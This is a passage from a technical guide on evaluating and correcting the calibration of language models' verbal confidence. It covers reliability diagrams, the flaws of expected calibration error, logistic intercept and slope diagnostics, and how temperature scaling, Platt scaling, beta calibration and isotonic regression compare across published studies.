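A *reliability diagram* plots the observed frequency on the vertical axis against the forecast on the horizontal axis. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The invented record of 1,000 answers gives three points, at (60%, 50%), (80%, 60%) and (95%, 80%), all below the diagonal. A bar chart underneath usually shows how many forecasts each point represents.

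Models tend to round their stated confidence to the nearest 5%, which makes it easy to plot each level as its own point. Averages of several responses take many more values, so forecasts are usually grouped into bins, but the diagram can then depend on the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different diagrams. There were only 86 forecasts, so moving a bin edge slightly could change a point a lot.

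Their alternative, called CORP, lets the data determine the bins. It assumes that a higher forecast never goes with a lower chance of the event, and it finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the outcomes. This is *isotonic regression*, and the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes it. Suppose a model gives 20 answers at each of three levels and gets 14 right at 70%, 12 right at 75% and 17 right at 90%. The observed frequencies are 70%, 60% and 85%, so the second is out of order. The algorithm pools the first two levels, which gives 26 right out of 40, or 65%, for both. The frequencies are now in order, so the algorithm stops. Each flat stretch of the curve acts as a bin. In Niamey, one weather model's forecasts from 17% to 38% all fell in one flat stretch, where it rained 12.5% of the time.

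CORP diagrams can also show how much of a deviation chance could explain. To draw a *consistency band* around the diagonal, the software simulates outcomes many times as if the forecasts were calibrated and redraws the curve each time. If the real curve leaves this band, chance is an unlikely explanation. A *confidence band* surrounds the fitted curve instead and shows where the true curve may lie. Both bands assume that the forecasts are independent, so they are too narrow when the data include several versions of one question.

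The curve also splits the Brier score into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. When the observed frequencies rise with the forecasts, as they do in the running example, these equal the reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms in Murphy's 1973 decomposition. The European weather centre's forecasts for Niamey had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the base rate every day. Their miscalibration was 0.066, so a perfect correction would have lowered the score to 0.200. Part of the miscalibration is probably noise, since the curve and the score use the same 86 days.

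Assuming that the curve rises can also hide a real problem. A model might write 50% when it has no idea, and be right less often on those answers than on its 40% answers. CORP would pool the two levels, so for stated confidence, the raw frequency at each level is worth plotting alongside the curve.

### How many answers are enough

If $n$ independent answers share a stated level and a fraction $f$ of them are correct, the standard error of that fraction is

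$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}}.$$

With 50 answers and 80% correct, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/50} = 0.057$, about 5.7 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 69% to 91%, which is too wide to show whether a stated 85% is accurate or too high. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, so 200 answers give an error of 2.8 points, and 400 give 2 points. In the running example, the standard errors at the three levels are 3.5, 2.8 and 1.8 points, while the gaps are 10, 20 and 15 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the gaps.

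These figures are valid only if the answers are independent. If 50 answers come from 10 questions asked five times each, and the model is always right or always wrong on a given question, there are effectively 10 observations and the standard error is 12.6 points. Grimbly handled this by *bootstrapping* over questions, which means repeatedly drawing questions at random with replacement, keeping all versions of each question together, and recalculating the result each time. The spread of the results measures the uncertainty.

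*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) repeats a suggestion from medical statistics to use at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without it when estimating a whole calibration curve. If the event is a correct answer, an accurate model will have fewer cases without it. A model that is right 80% of the time needs about 1,000 answers to produce 200 errors, and one that is right 95% of the time needs 4,000. With less data, Van Calster and colleagues consider it defensible to estimate only an intercept and a slope.

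### Why expected calibration error misleads

Most papers on language models summarize miscalibration with ECE. In the notation of the Brier score's decomposition, it is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert P_k - f_k\rvert ,$$

where $P_k$ is the average forecast in bin $k$ and $f_k$ the observed frequency. For the running example, with one bin per stated level, it is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.155. On average, the stated confidence is 15.5 points away from the observed frequency.

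The ECE is easy to understand, but it depends on the bins. Suppose a model states 60% for 100 answers, of which 80 are correct, and 70% for another 100, of which 50 are correct. With separate bins, the ECE is 0.20. If both groups fall into one bin, the average forecast and the observed frequency are both 65%, and the ECE is zero. The choice of bins also affects comparisons between methods. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared verbal confidence with a probe of the models' internal activity. With 15 bins, verbal confidence had a clearly lower ECE (0.037 against 0.050), but with 10 bins the two were almost equal (0.033 and 0.034).

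ECE is also too high in small samples. Chance moves the observed frequency up or down in each bin, and the absolute value counts both movements as error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 500 forecasts, all very close to 80%. Ten bins of 50 give an average ECE of about 0.045, and a hundred bins of five give about 0.13, although the true error is zero. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the size of this bias can differ between models, which makes rankings unreliable. The paper proposes subtracting an estimate of the bias. The corrected figure is more accurate, but *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that it can be slightly negative.

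In simulations based on image classifiers, *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that estimates of calibration error were less biased with bins holding equal numbers of forecasts than with bins of equal width, which put most of the forecasts into the top bin. Language models' stated confidence also clusters near certainty. However, equal-count bins work poorly when two thirds of the answers state the same confidence, because the software must divide identical forecasts arbitrarily. One bin per stated level, with rare levels merged, is usually better.

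More data and better bins do not fix the third problem, which is that ECE rewards a constant forecast. The constant 68% forecast for the running example has an ECE of zero, and in a test reported in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, a constant estimator scored 0.01. Something similar happens with real signals. On the same 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared calibrated verbal confidence with agreement between ten sampled answers, using 10 bins:

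| Signal | ECE (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Verbal confidence had half the ECE of agreement, but this was because it stayed close to the base rate of 28%. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones much better and had the better Brier score. Choosing between them by ECE would therefore mean picking the less useful one, so any report of ECE should also include the Brier score and its parts.

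### Diagnosing the error with an intercept and a slope

ECE measures the size of the error but not its direction. A regression proposed by the statistician David Cox in 1958 gives the direction and needs no bins. It relates the log-odds of the true chance $q$ to those of the stated probability $p$:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Calibrated forecasts have an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. The table shows what other values mean for forecasts of 80% and 20%.

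| Intercept | Slope | True chance behind "80%" | True chance behind "20%" | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 71% | 13% | Forecasts too high |
| +0.5 | 1 | 87% | 29% | Forecasts too low |
| 0 | 0.5 | 67% | 33% | Forecasts too extreme |
| 0 | 1.5 | 89% | 11% | Forecasts too close to 50% |

There are two versions of the intercept, and they answer different questions. To find out whether forecasts are too high or too low on average, statisticians fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept, which they call *calibration-in-the-large*. In the running example it is −1.04, so the stated confidence is much too high on average. When the regression estimates both numbers together, the slope is 0.56 and the intercept −0.30, with standard errors of about 0.07 and 0.14. The intercept is now closer to zero because the slope accounts for most of the overconfidence. The fitted line turns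 60%, 80% and 95% into 48%, 62% and 80%. (The slope of 0.55 and intercept of −0.22 given earlier match two of the levels exactly, whereas the regression weighs all 1,000 answers.)

A medical model described by Van Calster and colleagues had a similar profile. Its developers fitted it to data from 5,677 patients with chest pain at 18 centres to predict coronary artery disease. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its intercept was −1.04 and its slope was 0.63, so its risk estimates were too high and too extreme.

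The slope alone can mislead, because it is exactly 1 when every forecast is too high by the same amount in log-odds. *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration* (Stevens and Poppe, 2018) found that 30 of 40 papers that used the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction-market prices, reports both the slope and the intercept because the slope is easiest to interpret when the intercept is near zero. For confidence in answers, the intercept is often not near zero, since almost all the forecasts are above 50%. Even an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 don't guarantee calibration, because errors at different confidence levels can cancel, so the regression should accompany the diagram and not replace it.

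Forecasts of 0% and 100% need special treatment because their log-odds are infinite. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) limits predictions to between 0.000001 and 0.999999 and records how many lie at the extremes. A stated 100% has log-odds of 13.8 under that limit but 4.6 if the limit is 99%. When a language model states 100% for most of its answers, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in Dai and Wang's test, the limit largely determines the slope. Trying two limits shows whether the result depends on the choice.

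### Noise between repeated answers

A model with no tendency to exaggerate can still have a slope below 1 if the number it states varies randomly each time the user asks. The highest numbers in a record are high partly because those questions had a high chance of success and partly because the model happened to state more than it usually would. The observed frequency for these answers is therefore lower than the stated numbers. Among the lowest numbers, the observed frequency is higher than stated for the same reason.

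Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, worked out the effect for weather forecasts. Forecasters run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the share of runs in which an event occurs serves as its probability. Let $\pi$ be the probability that infinitely many runs would give and $\varepsilon$ the noise from using only a few. If the forecasts based on $\pi$ are perfectly calibrated, a straight line fitted to outcomes against the noisy forecasts has an expected slope of

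$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\pi)}{\operatorname{Var}(\pi)+\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)} .$$

The effect can be very large. For one category of temperature forecasts, 90% of the probabilities from 10 runs lay between 10% and 60%, but the observed frequencies at those two ends were 27% and 34%, and the slope was only 0.11. With 100 runs, the forecast range narrowed to between 19% and 41%, the observed frequencies ranged from 23% to 36%, and the slope rose to about 0.70.

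The same reasoning applies to any noisy forecast, including a language model's stated confidence. A practitioner can estimate the noise variance without knowing any outcomes by asking each question several times, computing the variance of the answers to each question, and averaging those variances across questions. Averaging $m$ independent responses divides the noise variance by $m$. In one of Murphy's configurations, repeated forecasts of the same market question had an average standard deviation of 0.094. If the noise-free forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.20 across questions, the expected slope would be 0.82 for single responses and 0.96 for averages of five. These slopes are for a straight line fitted to the probabilities. The slope in Cox's regression also flattens for the same reason, but not by exactly the same factor.

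Noise can also hide underconfidence. If a model hedges enough that its noise-free slope would be 1.2, single responses would have a slope of about 1.2 × 0.82 = 0.98 and look well calibrated. Averages of five responses would have a slope of about 1.15 and reveal the hedging. Averaging removes only random variation, so any bias the responses share remains.

The flattened slope is right for correcting single responses, because they are less informative than they look. But a map fitted to single responses would pull averages too far towards the base rate. The European weather centre has this problem because it evaluates past forecasts with 11 runs but issues live ones with 101. The calibration set should therefore use the same number of repeats, combined in the same way, as the forecasts the map will correct.

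## Choosing and fitting the correction map

A calibration set shows how often the model was right at each confidence level it stated. Those frequencies are noisy, and the model will later state confidence levels that aren't in the set. A correction map handles both problems by assuming something about the shape of the distortion. Temperature scaling makes a strong assumption and fits only one parameter, while histogram binning fits a separate value for each bin and assumes almost nothing about the shape. A map with stronger assumptions can be fitted with less data, but it introduces more error if those assumptions are false.

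### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every forecast by the same positive number $T$. If $p$ is the stated probability and $g(p)$ the corrected one, then

$$g(p) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. A $T$ above 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them away from it. (This temperature has nothing to do with the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's answers are.) To fit it, software searches for the $T$ with the best score on the calibration set, usually the logarithmic score. For the 1,000-answer example the best value is 2.28, which turns 60%, 80% and 95% into 54%, 65% and 78%.

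Temperature scaling fits only one value, so it can work with a small calibration set. It can correct confidence that is too extreme or too close to 50%, but not a shift up or down, because it leaves a stated 50% unchanged. Keeping 50% fixed is reasonable for yes-or-no forecasts, where a 50% chance of an event is also a 50% chance of its opposite. But 50% has no special status for confidence in an answer, since a random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time.

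Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proved that temperature scaling cannot repair a model that always states more than 50% and is right less than half the time. Call the model's accuracy $A$. The proof has four steps:

1. Every stated confidence is above 50%, so its log-odds are positive.
2. Dividing a positive number by a positive $T$ leaves it positive, so every corrected confidence is still above 50%.
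3. The average corrected confidence, $\bar g$, is therefore also above 50%.
4. The expected calibration error (ECE) is an average of absolute gaps, so it is at least as large as the absolute value of the average gap, which is $\bar g - A$.

Together these give

$$\text{ECE} \;\ge\; \bar g - A \;>\; \tfrac12 - A .$$

A model that is right 22.4% of the time therefore has an ECE above 0.276 at any temperature. For the same reason, the reliability term of its Brier score stays above 0.276², or 0.076.

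### Platt scaling and the linear log-odds function

Platt scaling adds an intercept, which removes this limit:

$$g(p) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

This is the regression Cox proposed for diagnosing miscalibration, so the intercept $a$ and slope $b$ from the diagnosis also define the correction. The map can undo a shift, a stretch, a compression or a combination of them. When $a = 0$, it is temperature scaling with $T = 1/b$.

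The fit is an ordinary logistic regression, with the log-odds of the stated number as the only input and the outcome $y$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong) as the target. Software finds the $a$ and $b$ that minimize

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\ln g(p_i) + (1-y_i)\ln\big(1-g(p_i)\big)\Big].$$

For the running example, the input log-odds are 0.405 for the 200 answers at 60%, 1.386 for the 300 at 80% and 2.944 for the 500 at 95%. The fit gives the same slope and intercept as the earlier diagnosis, 0.562 and −0.297. A stated 95% then has corrected log-odds of −0.297 + 0.562 × 2.944 = 1.36, or a probability of 80%. The average corrected confidence is 68%, the same as the accuracy. These two averages always match when a logistic regression with an unpenalized intercept is applied to its own calibration set, so a mismatch there points to a bug.

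Psychologists and forecasters often write the same map as the *linear log-odds function*,

$$g(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}},$$

with $\gamma = b$ and $\delta = e^{a}$. In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.56 and $\delta$ is 0.74. Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *BRcal*, fit this version with a general-purpose optimizer and recommend searching over $\ln\delta$, which can take any value, instead of $\delta$, which must stay positive. They prefer the Nelder–Mead algorithm to the faster L-BFGS because L-BFGS sometimes wandered off to extreme values. A logistic regression routine gives the same answer without these choices.

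Many implementations apply the logistic curve to the stated number instead of its log-odds, so that $g(p) = \sigma(a + bp)$. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) explain in *Beta calibration* that this suits the unbounded scores of support vector machines but not probabilities. No choice of $a$ and $b$ leaves every probability unchanged, so this version can miscalibrate forecasts that were already calibrated. In the running example it gives 46%, 66% and 78%, which are further from the observed 50%, 60% and 80% than the results of the log-odds version.

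The raw version is also sensitive to a common software default. *Pinocchio* (2026) fits its logistic regression to the raw stated confidence with the setting C=1.0 in the Python library scikit-learn, which penalizes large slopes. Raw probabilities differ by less than 1, so the curve needs a large slope, which the penalty shrinks. In the running example, the slope falls from 4.05 to 3.23. With only 100 answers in the same proportions, it falls to about 1.2, and the corrected values are 62%, 67% and 71%, which removes most of the difference between the groups. The penalty hardly matters on the log-odds scale, because the inputs are more spread out and the slope is small.

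Very small calibration sets need a different safeguard, because all the right answers may happen to have higher stated confidence than all the wrong ones, which makes the best slope infinite. Platt avoided this by replacing the targets 1 and 0 with $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$ and $1/(N_- + 2)$, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. With 18 right and 2 wrong, the targets become 0.95 and 0.25. With hundreds of each, the change is negligible.

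Kull and colleagues derive the logistic curve by assuming that the scores of right and wrong cases each follow a normal distribution with the same variance. Stated confidence piles up near 100% and is far from normally distributed. But *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) points out that the assumption is sufficient but not necessary, since many other pairs of distributions lead to the same curve. The curve is suitable if the observed log-odds lie near a straight line when plotted against the stated ones.

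### Beta calibration

Beta calibration allows that line to bend. Its formula has separate coefficients for the two parts of the log-odds:

$$g(p) = \sigma\big(c + u\ln p - v\ln(1-p)\big), \qquad u, v \ge 0 .$$

If $u = v$, this is Platt scaling on the log-odds, and if $u = v = 1$ and $c = 0$, it leaves every forecast unchanged. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) shows that on log-odds axes the map is roughly two straight lines that meet at 50%, with a slope close to $u$ for low forecasts and $v$ for high ones. The map can therefore correct a forecaster whose high forecasts are too extreme but whose low ones are not, though it can't move the bend away from 50%.

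Kull and colleagues fit the beta calibration map as a logistic regression with two inputs, $\ln p$ and $-\ln(1-p)$. Standard software may return a negative coefficient for one of them, which makes the map fall where it should rise. In that case, they suggest removing that input and refitting. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) instead searches over the logarithms of the coefficients $u$ and $v$, which keeps both positive.

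The running example has this problem. An unconstrained fit matches all three observed frequencies exactly, but with $u = -0.42$. If the model later stated 10%, the map would turn it into 53%, more than the 50% it gives for a stated 60%. Refitting without $\ln p$ gives $v = 0.68$ and $c = -0.65$, with sensible corrected values of 49%, 61% and 80%. The problem arises because the data lie between 50% and 100%, where $\ln p$ moves only from −0.69 to 0, so they contain little information about $u$. Beta calibration is therefore better suited to event forecasts on both sides of 50% than to confidence in answers, which is rarely below 50%.

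The evidence for beta calibration comes mostly from older classifiers. Kull and colleagues tested it on 41 datasets with naive Bayes and two versions of AdaBoost, which often give distorted probabilities. For naive Bayes and the AdaBoost version that pushes probabilities to extremes, beta calibration was significantly better than logistic calibration on both the Brier and logarithmic scores. However, that comparison applied the logistic curve to raw probabilities rather than log-odds. Beta calibration restricted to $u = v$, which is Platt scaling on the log-odds, ranked second in those tests, so much of the gain came from using log-odds.

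### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

*Histogram binning* divides the forecasts into bins and replaces each forecast with the fraction of calibration answers in its bin that were right. If bin $m$ contains $n_m$ calibration answers, of which $k_m$ were right, then $g(p) = k_m/n_m$ for every $p$ in the bin. For stated confidence, each common number can be its own bin. Because the method assumes no formula for the curve, it corrects a distortion of any shape, including one where the model is right less often when it states 50% than when it states 40%.

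The cost is noise. A frequency $f_k$ estimated from $n_k$ independent answers has a variance of $f_k(1-f_k)/n_k$, and a share $n_k/N$ of future answers will use it. On new answers, the estimation errors therefore worsen the expected Brier score by

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{N}\cdot\frac{f_k(1-f_k)}{n_k} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k(1-f_k).$$

The added error grows with the number of levels $K$ and shrinks with the size $N$ of the calibration set. It is 0.00065 for the three levels of the running example. For a model that used 20 levels, with a typical $f_k(1-f_k)$ of 0.2, it would be 0.02 with 200 calibration answers, while a perfect correction in the running example reduces the error by only 0.025.

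*Isotonic regression*, the non-decreasing fit behind the CORP diagrams, reduces this noise by pooling levels whose frequencies are out of order. Among all non-decreasing maps, it has the lowest Brier score on the calibration set. The pooling algorithm moves up the list of stated numbers, merges a level with the one before it if its frequency is lower, and then checks the merged group against the level below. That backward check matters because one bad level can undo several good ones:

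| Stated | Right / answers | Observed | After pooling 85% and 90% | After pooling with 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 / 10 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 14 / 20 | 70% | 70% | 67% |
| 85% | 15 / 20 | 75% | 66% | 67% |
| 90% | 18 / 30 | 60% | 66% | 67% |
| 100% | 36 / 40 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

For a stated confidence not in the calibration set, common software draws a straight line between its neighbours. A stated 95% would become about 79%, halfway between 67% and 90%. Anything below 60% would become 60%, since the data don't cover that range.

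Both methods can return 0% or 100%. If the model was right on all 8 answers at its highest confidence level, the map corrects that level to 100%, and a single later mistake there makes the logarithmic score infinite. *Pinocchio* limits isotonic output to between 1% and 99%. For separate bins, adding one right and one wrong answer to each bin's counts also avoids 0% and 100%, and the adjustment shrinks as the sample grows, so 8 out of 8 becomes 9/10 and 80 out of 80 becomes 81/82.

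In the running example, the observed frequencies already rise with the stated confidence levels, so isotonic regression pools no levels and returns 50%, 60% and 80%, the same as using one bin per level. The table compares all the maps on the answers used to fit them.

| Map | Fitted values | 60% becomes | 80% becomes | 95% becomes | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | 80% | 95% | 0.2273 |
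| Temperature scaling | T = 2.28 | 54% | 65% | 78% | 0.2032 |
| Platt on the raw number | slope 4.05, intercept −2.58 | 46% | 66% | 78% | 0.2035 |
| Platt on the log-odds | slope 0.56, intercept −0.30 | 48% | 62% | 80% | 0.2022 |
| Beta, with u = 0 | v = 0.68, c = −0.65 | 49% | 61% | 80% | 0.2020 |
| Isotonic or one bin per level | three frequencies | 50% | 60% | 80% | 0.2020 |

Every map achieves at least 94% of the possible improvement. Isotonic regression beats Platt scaling on the log-odds by only 0.0002, and part of that lead would disappear on new answers because isotonic regression estimates three values and Platt scaling estimates two. If the observed frequencies were the true ones, using separate frequencies would give a better expected score than Platt scaling only with more than about 1,400 calibration answers.

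### Few distinct values, and 0% and 100%

Language models state only a few distinct confidence levels, and isotonic regression can merge some of them. In Shen's experiment, it reduced the number of levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. A threshold for accepting answers cannot separate answers with the same corrected confidence. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps every level distinct.

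The limit that keeps the log-odds of a stated 0% or 100% finite also affects the corrected values at other confidence levels. Suppose the 500 answers at 95% in the running example had been at 100%, with the same 80% right. If the software replaces 100% with 99% before fitting, Platt scaling turns 60%, 80% and 100% into 51%, 59% and 80%. If it uses 99.9999% instead, the slope falls from 0.32 to 0.09, and the results are 55%, 57% and 80%. The more extreme limit leaves the corrected value for 100% unchanged but nearly merges the two lower levels. A later answer at 95%, which this calibration set lacks, would become 70% with the first limit and 60% with the second.

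A limit of 99% or 99.5% is usually safer, since few models use 100% differently from 99%. If 100% is very common, the practitioner can map it directly to its observed frequency and fit the curve only to the other answers. The practitioner should then check that the curve doesn't exceed that frequency just below 100%.

### Several options that must sum to one

A model can give a probability for every option on a multiple-choice question or in a forecast with several outcomes. If each probability is corrected separately, they no longer add up to 100%. Temperature scaling has a version for this case, but it was designed for neural networks, whose raw outputs, called *logits*, can be any number. The *softmax* function turns $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into the probabilities $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$.

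Wang, Szarvas and colleagues (2024) show in *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* that this routine flattens stated probabilities when they are entered as if they were logits. Because all the inputs lie between 0 and 1, every output at a temperature of 1 lies between $1/(K-1+e)$ and $e/(K-1+e)$, where $K$ is the number of options. A stated 100% becomes 73% with two options and 35% with six. On a set of film reviews, the stated probabilities were overconfident, which calls for a temperature above 1, but the fitted temperature was 0.31 because it also had to offset the flattening.

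Their solution is to recover usable logits by inverting the softmax. The logarithm of each probability, plus any constant, will do, because the constant cancels out. The corrected probabilities are

$$g_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1/T}} .$$

To correct a model's stated probabilities for several options, the practitioner raises each one to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and divides by the sum of the results. With two options whose probabilities sum to one, this is ordinary temperature scaling. Dividing by the sum makes the corrected probabilities add up to 100% even if the stated ones did not. Suppose a model rates the emotion in a sentence as 80% sadness, 5% each for joy, love, anger and fear, and 0% surprise. A temperature of 1.75 turns the 80% into 55% and each 5% into 11%. The 0% stays at zero at any temperature, so the practitioner should first raise zeros to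 a small value such as 1%.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral 8×7B, using tasks with 2, 6 and 60 categories. With random sampling turned off, the ECE fell in all nine combinations:

| Task | Claude 2 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2 categories) | 3.7% to 3.1% | 5.2% to 1.0% | 3.4% to 1.8% |
| Emotions (6) | 7.1% to 3.3% | 7.8% to 3.9% | 16.9% to 4.9% |
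| User requests (60) | 14.5% to 7.2% | 11.1% to 7.8% | 15.3% to 10.0% |

For Claude 3 Sonnet on emotions, though, the logarithmic score worsened from 2.11 to 2.30, so the lower ECE did not mean better forecasts overall. The best temperature varied from 0.64 to 1.75, so some forecasts needed sharpening and others flattening.

A full set of probabilities also loosens the limit that Shen proved. As the temperature rises, the probabilities of all $K$ options approach $1/K$, so confidence in an answer to a four-option question can fall toward 25% instead of stopping at 50%.

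### How the maps compare on language models

Shen's experiment is the most detailed comparison for stated confidence. It tested eleven open models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions for which common misconceptions suggest wrong answers. Each model gave a letter and a whole-number confidence in one response, at temperature zero. Shen fitted every map to 200 questions per test and evaluated it on the remaining 1,271 from ARC and 617 from TruthfulQA. Shen shuffled the TruthfulQA options because the version used always listed the correct one first.

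The table gives the ECE on the test questions. An asterisk marks cases where the fitted temperature reached 100, the highest value allowed.

| Model | Test | Accuracy | Uncorrected | Platt | Isotonic | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | ARC | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.168* |
| | TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.283* |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | ARC | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.139 |
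| | TruthfulQA | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.101* |
| Qwen2.5 3B | ARC | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| | TruthfulQA | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.059 | 0.064 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| | TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.080 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
| | TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.101 | 0.119 |
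| Llama 3.2 1B | ARC | 26.4% | 0.546 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.240* |
| | TruthfulQA | 24.8% | 0.539 | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.254* |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ARC | 63.5% | 0.240 | 0.040 | 0.049 | 0.110 |
| | TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.089* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ARC | 75.8% | 0.164 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.114 |
| | TruthfulQA | 50.7% | 0.401 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.055 |
| Gemma 3 1B | ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.030 | 0.028 | 0.262* |
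| | TruthfulQA | 23.7% | 0.675 | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.278* |
| Gemma 3 4B | ARC | 72.6% | 0.224 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.038 |
| | TruthfulQA | 41.2% | 0.541 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.104 |
| Gemma 3 12B | ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| | TruthfulQA | 67.1% | 0.262 | 0.085 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The average ECE over the 22 rows is 0.343 without correction, 0.122 with temperature scaling, 0.055 with Platt scaling and 0.051 with isotonic regression. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% in every row, so the models that were wrong most often had the largest calibration errors. In the eight rows with an asterisk, accuracy was below 50%, and the error after temperature scaling was 0.2 to 3.0 points above the theoretical minimum. Temperature scaling couldn't reach the minimum because even a temperature of 100 only lowers a stated 99% to 51%.

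Platt scaling and isotonic regression were too close to separate. Isotonic regression had the lower error in 12 rows and Platt scaling in 7, mostly by a point or two. With 200 calibration questions, the observed accuracy alone has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so gaps of a point or two are weak evidence that either method is better. When accuracy was above 50%, temperature scaling often did about as well as Platt scaling. The comparison slightly favored temperature scaling, because Shen chose the temperature that minimized the ECE but fitted the Platt map by logistic regression.

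No map helped Qwen2.5 14B on ARC. Its error was already 0.023, and every correction made it slightly worse. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern when isotonic regression was applied to the stated confidence of three models across seven datasets. The ECE fell in 19 of 21 combinations, in one case from 0.549 to 0.021. It rose in the other two, where it had started at only 0.014 and 0.005. If the fitted intercept and slope are within noise of 0 and 1, it is better to leave the stated confidence uncorrected.

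Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, compared four maps on two 3-billion-parameter models, fitting each map to half the answers and testing it on the other half:

| Model and question set | Uncorrected | Platt | Isotonic | Histogram binning | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.302 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, NQ-Open | 0.555 | 0.016 | 0.054 | 0.033 | 0.304 |
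| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.232 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQ-Open | 0.507 | 0.036 | 0.057 | 0.191 | 0.245 |

Temperature scaling failed on the three rows where confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 50 points, so accuracy was below 50%. Platt scaling worked everywhere. Histogram binning left a larger error on MMLU than no correction did. Sampling noise can't explain this, because PopQA and MMLU each have about 14,000 questions and the bins should have been accurate to within a point or two. A problem with the bins or the software seems more likely than a weakness of the method.

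Other comparisons also favour a map with an intercept, but they disagree about how much the rest of its form matters. For models that revise computer code, *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that replacing Platt scaling with binning or isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which corrects confidence expressed in words, reports that Platt scaling consistently beat the other three methods.

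Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, tested temperature scaling, Platt scaling, beta calibration and isotonic regression on seven models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, TruthfulQA and a set of open-ended questions. All four maps substantially reduced the calibration error of Llama 3.3 70B's token confidence. The uncorrected errors of its stated confidence were too large to fit on the chart comparing the maps. Combining a map with fine-tuning often reduced the error further. Nikas and colleagues counted every unreadable response as a wrong answer with 100% confidence. This scores the model cautiously, but a map fitted to such data will also lower the confidence of readable answers stated with 100% confidence.

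### Choosing a map by sample size and bias shape

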